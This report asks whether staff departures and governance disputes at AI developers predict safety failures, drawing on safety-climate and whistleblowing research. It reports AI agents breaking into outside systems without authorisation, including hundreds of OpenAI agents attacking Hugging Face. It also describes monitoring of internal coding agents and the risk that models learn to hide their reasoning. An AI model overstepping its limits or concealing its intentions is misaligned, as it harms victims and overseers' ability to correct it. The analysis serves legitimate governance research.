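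Google's best-known comparable departure is that of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. He left in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, but said that Google had acted responsibly. A rater who counted every safety-related departure against the employer would penalise Google for Hinton's, even though he defended the company.

CNN reported in January 2026 that three members of xAI's small safety team had announced their departures around the time of the scandal over Grok's sexualised images. None gave a reason, and the timing alone does not show that they left over Grok's safeguards or that the safeguards weakened because they left. The Future of Life Institute later found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. If that is right, even a few departures could matter a great deal there.

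These cases are too few and too different to rank the companies by turnover. The AI Safety Index also covers them unevenly. Its 2026 Governance evidence mentions resignations over safety at OpenAI but none at Anthropic, although Sharma had left about four months before the evidence deadline. Coxon left after the deadline, so the next edition is the first that his case could affect.

Hiring by rivals partly explains OpenAI's loss of safety staff. SignalFire found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. Leike, Schulman and Vallone all left OpenAI for Anthropic and continued working on safety, so the industry kept their help. People also move the other way. In February 2026, OpenAI hired its head of preparedness, who oversees its work on catastrophic risks, from Anthropic.

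Raters could measure turnover without relying on resignation letters by listing the people who wrote each company's safety papers in one year and checking how many still worked there a year later. This would miss staff who never publish, but it would count quiet departures the same way as publicized ones.

### Research output after the exits

If the departures had seriously damaged OpenAI's safety research, the company should eventually have published less of it. The Future of Life Institute used Zach Stein-Perlman's count of publications that could help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or loss of control. The count includes work on the inner workings of models, on supervising systems that outperform people, and on tests for dangerous abilities.

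| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 7 | 3 |

OpenAI published more of this research in 2024, the year of the best-known departures, than in 2023. At its early 2025 pace, it would have produced six or seven publications that year, about as many as in 2024. These numbers don't indicate a collapse, although Anthropic published three times as much as OpenAI in early 2025.

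Research is published months after it is done, so some of the 2024 total reflects the work of people who had already left. Leike, for example, co-wrote two OpenAI papers released in June 2024, one on finding the concepts a model uses internally and one on training models to spot errors in code. The early 2025 figure is a better test, but it covers less than six months and only three publications. A simple count also gives minor results the same weight as major ones.

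The company could also publish as many safety papers as before while abandoning its hardest long-term work. The Superalignment team was trying to work out how to control systems that did not yet exist, and a later paper on monitoring present models may be useful without replacing that work. A rater would need to compare the subjects of the papers as well as their number.

### Better monitoring of internal models

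OpenAI improved most clearly in how it supervises the models its own staff use. This matters for long-term safety because a model that pursued its own goals might do harm inside the company before any public release. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no public plan at OpenAI for controlling such a model, and no safeguards in use.

By June 2026, OpenAI had described a working system for monitoring its internal coding agents. According to the Future of Life Institute, one of OpenAI's most capable reasoning models reviews the agents' activity, including their instructions, written reasoning and tool use, and alerts the company when an agent appears to go against what the user wanted or break security rules. OpenAI says the system covers all its standard internal uses of coding agents.

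The system depends partly on models writing out their reasoning honestly. OpenAI told the institute that it had accidentally rewarded or penalised some released models for their written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its intentions. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and found no clear evidence that monitoring had become less effective. Disclosing the mistake is a good sign, but outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account. One of the institute's reviewers doubted that written reasoning reveals how a model reaches its answers.

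OpenAI has also resumed large grants for outside research. It offered $10 million through a Superalignment programme in 2023, and in February 2026 it committed $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. Supporting outside researchers partly offsets the loss of OpenAI's own staff, but it does not give the company more employees who can object to a release.

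These improvements make it harder to argue that the 2024 departures began a steady decline. They do not prove that the departures were harmless, because OpenAI might have built better monitoring sooner if the Superalignment team had stayed. Public criticism from those who left may also have pushed the company to improve.

### Weaker commitments across the industry

OpenAI's safety framework became less strict in one important respect about a year after the Superalignment leaders left. The first version, from 2023, let the company deploy a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. Under the April 2025 version, the company instead judges whether the safeguards for a high-risk model are good enough. That version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection.

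The new framework still commits OpenAI to halting development of a model that reaches its "critical" level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. But someone who took the departures as a sign that safety practice would weaken could reasonably cite the loosened rules as confirmation.

The main difficulty is that other leading companies made similar changes. The Future of Life Institute describes the following retreats:

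- **Google DeepMind** said in its first framework that it would put development on hold if its safeguards fell behind. The second said only that it might, and later versions dropped the commitment.
- **Anthropic** abandoned its promise to pause on its own in February 2026 and made any delay depend partly on whether it has a significant lead over competitors.
- **Meta** replaced an instruction to stop at its highest risk threshold with one to develop the model with mitigations.

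None of these companies had a run of safety resignations as well known as OpenAI's. Competition better explains a change they all made, and both OpenAI and Anthropic refer to competitors in their new conditions. The departures may still have made it easier for OpenAI to loosen its rules, because people who would have objected had left. To test that, a researcher would need to know who reviewed the new framework and what objections they raised.

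The comparison with rivals is imperfect because the companies affect one another. Google DeepMind softened its language about two months before OpenAI's revision, so OpenAI cannot have started the trend. But Anthropic and Meta acted a year later, and OpenAI's decision may have influenced theirs.

### OpenAI's Existential Safety grades

In one domain, the AI Safety Index grades companies on how well they are preparing for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The domain covers strategy, monitoring of internal models, internal safety research and support for outside researchers. OpenAI's grade in this domain fell to an F in July 2025, when reviewers cited high turnover and unmet Superalignment commitments. It rose in the next two editions.

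| Edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | D | F | D- |
| Winter 2025 | D | D | D |
| Summer 2026 | D+ | D+ | D |

OpenAI received an F for a score of 0.67, just below the 0.7 needed for a D-. Even if all six reviewers graded the domain, one of them could have lifted OpenAI to a D- by raising its grade by one step, say from a D- to a D, which would have added 0.05 (0.3 ÷ 6) to the score. Google DeepMind received its D- with 0.77, only a tenth of a point more than OpenAI.

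OpenAI's grade recovered in less than five months, measured between the evidence deadlines. Senior researchers are hard to replace that quickly, so the higher grade probably does not reflect a rebuilt team. New work may have impressed reviewers, or they may have given the earlier departures less weight.

The panel also grew for the December edition, when Sharon Li and Yi Zeng joined all six reviewers from July 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. If all eight graded this domain and the original six still averaged 0.67, the two newcomers would have needed to average about 2.0, a C, to bring OpenAI up to a D. Under the July 2025 grading scale, a C required a strategy "likely to prevent catastrophic risks from superintelligent AI". The institute found in December that no company had any explicit plan for controlling such systems, so the newcomers are unlikely to explain the whole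 rise. The panel changed again in 2026, when two of the original six left and Robert Trager joined.

Reviewers lowered the grade partly because people had left, so the F is not independent evidence that the departures harmed safety. By July 2026 they were judging OpenAI mainly on other evidence. They found "no explicit safety strategy" at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, but ranked the three above the other companies because of their research and support for outside researchers.

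The same departures could count again under Governance. In its July 2025 evidence for that domain, the Future of Life Institute described all six departures in the first table, along with Campbell's exit, Todor Markov's resignation over the exit agreements and Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal.

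## Whether such episodes predict safety failures

Research in older industries modestly supports the idea that a company's reporting culture predicts its safety failures. Work groups that think their managers take safety seriously later have somewhat fewer injuries, and companies whose staff make more use of internal complaint systems later face fewer lawsuits. But these studies measured whole workforces, not public controversies like those at OpenAI. There is hardly any evidence yet for AI developers, and the companies with the best governance grades in December 2025 still had incidents in 2026.

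### Safety climate and injuries

Psychologists who study industrial accidents measure safety climate, which is what workers think of their employer's safety policies, procedures and practices. They usually use a questionnaire to ask workers whether managers care about safety and whether time pressure forces people to cut corners. Of the concepts that have been well studied, safety climate is the most similar to reporting culture.

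*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) pooled 90 published studies of workers, including steelworkers, health-care staff, fishermen and soldiers. Safety climate, meaning how workers perceive safety policies and practices, had a correlation of −0.39 with accidents and injuries across 421 work groups or organisations, but only −0.14 across more than 27,000 individuals. Climate therefore accounts for about 15% of the variation in injuries among groups and 2% among individuals. This is a reason for raters to give more weight to an opinion that a whole team shares than to one employee's resignation letter.

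The group result was stronger when injury data came from medical records or reports to the US workplace safety regulator (a correlation of −0.42) than when workers reported their own injuries (−0.21). The result therefore does not depend on workers who complain about everything on the same questionnaire.

Climate was more closely linked to behaviour than to injuries. It correlated at 0.59 with safety participation, which covers voluntary acts such as helping colleagues, speaking up and whistleblowing. This supports the argument that staff in a poor climate are less likely to warn of a hazard, although only three of the group samples measured participation.

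Many of the 90 studies measured climate and injuries at the same time, so they cannot show which came first. The researchers also searched only for peer-reviewed articles. Journals tend to favour positive results, so the true links may be somewhat weaker.

### Injuries also affect the climate

*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) separated studies that counted injuries after the safety climate survey from those that counted them before it. Safety climate correlated at −0.24 with later injuries, based on 448 groups. Earlier injuries correlated slightly more strongly, at −0.29, with the climate measured afterwards. Workers who have seen colleagues get hurt apparently think worse of their employer's safety practices.

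People can misread the order of events at AI companies too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom blames his dismissal on his dealings with METR, which investigated the attack. The dismissals may therefore have resulted partly from the attack, but anyone who counted both without checking the dates could mistake the dismissals for an early warning of it.

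The forecasts also varied a lot across settings. Beus and colleagues estimated that the true correlation with later injuries would lie between −0.65 and 0.18 in 95% of settings, a range that includes zero. The link was weaker in studies that counted injuries over a longer period, and the average period was only about nine months. This supports giving old episodes less weight, as the AI Safety Index does, but does not show where the cut-off should be.

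The result most relevant to catastrophic risk is that climate correlated more weakly with later injuries in studies that counted only injuries serious enough to report to the regulator (−0.08) than in studies that also counted minor injuries (−0.26). This is also one of the least certain results. Only two samples, with 50 groups between them, covered serious injuries alone, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

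Some parts of the questionnaires predicted injuries better than others. Workers' views of their managers' commitment to safety and of safety reporting each had a correlation of −0.30 with later injuries. The result for managers' commitment came from ten samples and was fairly consistent, while the result for reporting came from only three. Views of safety communication and procedures each had a weak positive correlation of 0.19, meaning that groups with better scores had slightly more injuries, though this could be chance.

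Some surveys also asked how dangerous the job was. Beus and colleagues argue that this question does not belong in a measure of safety climate, because firefighting is dangerous even in a well-run fire service. Including it made the link between past injuries and safety climate look stronger than it was. A governance grade would have a similar flaw if reviewers lowered it because a model had caused harm, since the grade would then partly measure the outcome it was supposed to predict.

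*How it safety climate formed* (He et al., 2019) cites both meta-analyses when it calls safety climate "a robust predictor of safety outcomes". That fairly describes the direction of the link, but its size is modest.

### What a correlation of −0.24 is worth

Suppose that 100 of 200 work groups have a poor safety climate and 100 of the 200 go on to have many injuries. With a correlation of −0.24 between safety climate and injuries, 62 of the groups with a poor climate would have many injuries, compared with 38 of the groups with a good climate.

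In the earlier invented example, public episodes were three times as common at careless AI developers as at careful ones, so one episode raised the probability that a developer was careless from 30% to 56%. Here the ratio is 62 ÷ 38, or about 1.6, which would raise the probability only to about 41%. If reporting culture at AI companies worked like safety climate in other workplaces, evidence of a poor one would be a real but fairly small warning.

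A rare and extreme episode, such as OpenAI's threat to employees' earned equity, could be stronger evidence of future safety failures than this, but there is no comparable measurement of how much stronger.

### Complaints inside the company

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analyses nearly two million reports to the internal hotlines of more than 1,000 listed American companies. NAVEX Global, which runs such hotlines, supplied the data.

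The researchers found that companies with more reports later had fewer and smaller fines and lawsuits. This supports the explanation that many reports mean staff trust the system and managers learn of problems early. The researchers also tested the opposing explanation, that many reports mean a company has many problems, which predicted more fines and lawsuits.

In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the two researchers gave figures from an earlier version of the study. They expressed the difference in standard deviations, a measure of how far companies typically differ from the average.

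| Outcome when use of the hotline is one standard deviation higher | After one year | Over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Pending lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total settlement amounts | 8.9% lower | 20.4% lower |

These links do not prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits. The researchers adjusted for related differences between companies, but good management could still lead to both a well-used hotline and fewer lawsuits. Companies with weaker corporate governance used their hotlines less.

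The finding is still a warning to raters that a simple count of complaints could mislead them. If an AI company published its hotline statistics, a large number of reports might be a good sign.

The study is also relevant to whether raters should count disputes unrelated to safety. Human resources matters such as discrimination and harassment made up 54.9% of the reports, and workplace safety only 8.1%. The measure that predicted fewer lawsuits therefore consisted mostly of ordinary staff complaints, which gives some support to using a broad indicator of reporting culture. But some of the lawsuits may have been about the same kinds of complaint, so the study does not show that companies that handle harassment reports well also make safer products.

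Stubben and Welch's study is even less relevant to OpenAI's exit agreements, which restricted what former staff could tell outsiders. They studied reports to management, and found no evidence that companies whose hotlines received more reports were also reported to regulators more often.

### Employee reviews as an early warning

Campbell and Shang (2021), in *Tone at the Bottom*, came closer to the kind of forecast that AI ratings need. They searched anonymous employee reviews on Glassdoor for words that were more common in reviews of companies that later broke the law than in reviews of similar companies that did not. They combined these words into an index of misconduct risk and tested it on data they had not used to build it.

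Good Jobs First, a nonprofit whose Violation Tracker database the researchers used, lists some of the words, including "harass", "hostile" and "favoritism", but also "compliance" and "meritocracy".

The index helped predict violations even after the researchers adjusted for each company's size, financial performance, press coverage, industry and past violations. Adjusting for press coverage is especially useful here because it reduces the risk that the index merely identifies famous companies. The index was most useful for longer-term forecasts and for companies with little history of misconduct. It also tended to rise before employees made whistleblower complaints. Campbell and Shang do not report in their summary how much the forecasts improved, so readers cannot compare this result with the correlations for safety climate.

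Some of the apparent prediction may be early detection of hidden misconduct, which is nearly as useful to an outsider as a forecast. In *Firm Reputation Following Financial Misconduct*, Makridis and Zhou found that employees' ratings of their company fell by 0.20 standard deviations during the years when it was committing financial misconduct. The fall was concentrated among older employees and those who worked in the same state as the headquarters, who may have been closer to the misconduct.

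AI raters could try the same method, since anonymous reviews exist for companies that few journalists cover. They would need to check whether the reviews predicted dangerous behaviour by models, because Campbell and Shang's index predicted corporate violations in general. A small developer might also have too few reviews for the method to work.

### The Texas City explosion

Accident inquiries often find that staff were afraid to report problems. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180 others. The US Chemical Safety Board (2007) concluded in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* that managers had not encouraged staff to report safety problems, and that some staff feared retaliation if they did.

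BP also set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five American refineries. In 2007 the panel reported that BP had not established a trusting and open environment at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting. It was positive about the other two, Cherry Point and Carson.

These findings make it more plausible that silence can contribute to a disaster, but they cannot show that silence predicts one, because investigators start from an accident and work backwards. To test a prediction, they would also have to count the plants where staff were just as afraid and nothing exploded. Toledo and Whiting had the same problem as Texas City but no comparable explosion in those years. Three of the five refineries had a poor environment, so an explosion at a refinery picked at random would have had a 60% chance of striking one of them.

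Hindsight is another difficulty, because people may remember a plant's warning signs more clearly once they know it has exploded. The Baker panel surveyed refinery workers after the explosion, so its results could partly reflect the effect of injuries on safety climate.

Texas City did have one important earlier warning. According to the Chemical Safety Board, consultants surveyed more than 1,000 people at the refinery in late 2004 and found widespread fear of a fatal accident. Hindsight cannot have affected the answers, but the survey is well known because the explosion followed it. Similar surveys at plants that never exploded would have attracted far less attention.

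The Baker panel also found that BP had mistaken improving personal injury rates for a sign that it was controlling the risk of major fires and explosions. This limits what AI raters can learn from research on workplace injuries, because a culture that prevents frequent minor accidents may not prevent a rare disaster. Likewise, a developer could reduce everyday chatbot errors without getting better at controlling a dangerous model.

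### Surveys are better evidence than scandals

None of these studies tested whether public controversies predict safety failures. The researchers surveyed workforces, counted hotline reports or read large numbers of reviews. People who rate AI companies usually have only a few reported episodes to go on, and these may not be typical of the company.

The research therefore supports asking AI companies for anonymous staff surveys more strongly than it supports counting news stories. OpenAI's exit agreements are a partial exception, because they applied to departing staff generally and so were part of how the company normally worked. The 2023 board crisis has no close equivalent in this research.

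### Governance grades and the 2026 incidents

In its December 2025 ratings, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B- for Governance and Accountability, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 8 November 2025, before models from these companies reached outside computer systems without authorisation in 2026, so the grades can serve as a rough forecast. The Summer 2026 grades would be a worse test because the institute collected evidence for them until June, and Anthropic's earliest known case dates from April.

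All four companies had at least one such case, so no set of grades could have separated companies with incidents from companies without them. For the same reason, a correlation between the grades and whether a company had an incident cannot be calculated.

Counting incidents might reveal differences, but the count depends on what a researcher treats as one incident. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, which is one incident if a researcher counts victims or about 700 if they count agents. Anadolu Agency reported that month that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Counting victims gives three incidents, but counting the faulty tests might give a different number.

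In Summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute added an indicator for how companies handle harm that their systems cause or allegedly cause. It placed the indicator under Current Harms rather than Governance, so researchers can still test whether Governance grades predict incidents. They should not use the overall score for this test, because it now partly reflects incidents that have already happened.

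### How soon OpenAI and Anthropic responded

Good governance should help a company find, disclose and correct problems sooner, even if it may not prevent every incident. Dates for three cases or groups of cases at OpenAI and Anthropic allow a first comparison.

| | OpenAI, July attack | OpenAI, September case | Anthropic, three organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance grade, December 2025 | C+ | C+ | B- |
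| When it happened | 11–13 July | 20 September | From April |
| When the company identified it | 20 July | By 25 September | By 30 July |
| When it became public | 16 July, through Hugging Face | By 25 September | 30 July |
| First known correction | 20 July | By 25 September | By 31 August |

OpenAI described the July attack in a technical report the following month, and Press Trust of India covered the September case. Anthropic described its corrections in a post on 31 August. It had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

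OpenAI traced the July attack to its own agents a week after the attack ended and disclosed the September case within five days. Anthropic announced its earliest case at least three months after it happened. On these dates, OpenAI responded faster despite its lower governance grade, the opposite of what a valid grade should predict.

But the cases are hard to compare. Hugging Face had announced the attack four days before OpenAI identified its agents, so OpenAI's quick discovery may have depended more on Hugging Face than on its own staff. An attack by hundreds of agents is also easier to notice than a small breach during a misconfigured test. Anthropic made its announcement ten days after OpenAI's discovery, and the news from OpenAI may have prompted it to recheck old tests.

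A quick correction may also fail. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks over the summer but still had the September case. Reuters reported a fourth hacking incident at Anthropic that month. To judge whether a correction worked, a researcher would need to know whether each incident happened before or after it.

Ranking all four companies would require the same dates for Google DeepMind and Meta, whose lower grades make them important to the comparison. It would also require the date an employee first raised a concern, which companies rarely publish. Reporting culture should most clearly affect how long the company takes to respond to that concern.

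### Why the 2026 incidents settle so little

Four companies are far too few for a reliable result. Even if researchers agreed on how to measure the outcome, a correlation among four companies would have to be stronger than 0.95 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Links between safety climate and injuries are much weaker than that.

The companies also gave their models different opportunities to cause an incident. A developer that runs more agents, or tests their hacking skills more often, creates more opportunities. If one company has four incidents in 40 million hours of agent activity and another has one in 5 million hours, the first company's rate is half the second's, even though it has more incidents.

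Some of the 2026 cases involved the same outside testing contractor. If the contractor made a mistake that affected several companies, those cases are not independent evidence about each company's governance. They may mainly reflect the quality of the contractor's work and how carefully the companies checked it.

Researchers also know about these incidents only because someone disclosed them. A company with a good reporting culture may find and admit more of its incidents, and so appear less safe. For example, if an open company discloses nine of its ten incidents and a secretive one discloses six of its twenty, the public will hear of more incidents at the open company even though it had half as many.

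Underreporting also affects injury research. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that employees fail to report up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses, for reasons such as fear of discipline. A workplace where people are afraid to report injuries can therefore look safer in the statistics than it is.

Adding the other four companies in the December 2025 Index would not solve this. xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek received a D for Governance, and Alibaba Cloud a D+. If they had fewer known incidents, the reason could be better control of their models, but it could also be fewer agents, weaker monitoring or less disclosure.

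### What a proper test would need

To test this properly, researchers would first list governance and employment episodes before knowing the outcomes. They could publish a list of every episode at every developer up to the end of 2026, then count incidents in 2027 and 2028. They should mark the episodes that pass the connection test, to find out whether those predict incidents better than disputes about pay or sales do. At least two people should classify each episode without seeing each other's answers. Beus and colleagues did this with the studies in their meta-analysis, and their two coders agreed 91% of the time before discussing their differences.

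The researchers would then need a definition of an incident that applied equally to every company. They might count each time a model entered an outside system without permission, and grade it by the harm it caused. They should also gather reports from victims, outside assessors and regulators, so that the count does not depend on how willing each company is to disclose its own incidents. California already requires large developers to report the most serious incidents to the state, but a break-in that injures nobody may fall outside the legal definition.

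The analysis would also have to separate the effect of the episodes from differences in company size, press coverage and the amount of agent activity. A standard formula for counts of rare events is:

log(expected incidents) = log(agent hours) + *a* + *b* × episodes + *c* × company size + *d* × press coverage

The researchers would estimate *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* from the data, with *b* measuring how strongly the episodes predict incidents. If *b* were 0.2, each additional episode would be associated with about 22% more incidents at companies that were otherwise alike. If *b* were close to 0, the episodes would add little or nothing to the forecast. With only four companies, the formula would have as many unknowns as companies, so it could fit almost any result perfectly, whether or not the episodes mattered.

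A large enough sample will be hard to find. If the true correlation were −0.24, as it is between safety climate and later injuries, researchers would need about 134 companies for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level. Following nine companies for fifteen years would give 135 yearly records, but a company's record one year is closely related to its record the next, so these would provide much less information than records from 135 separate companies.

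Researchers could get a larger sample more quickly by comparing teams within companies, as many studies of safety climate do. An outside assessor could survey each team that builds or tests models, then count how often the agents it controls exceeded their limits over the next nine months. The assessor should take that count from automatic monitoring records rather than the teams' own reports, because teams that feel safe reporting problems would otherwise appear to have more of them.
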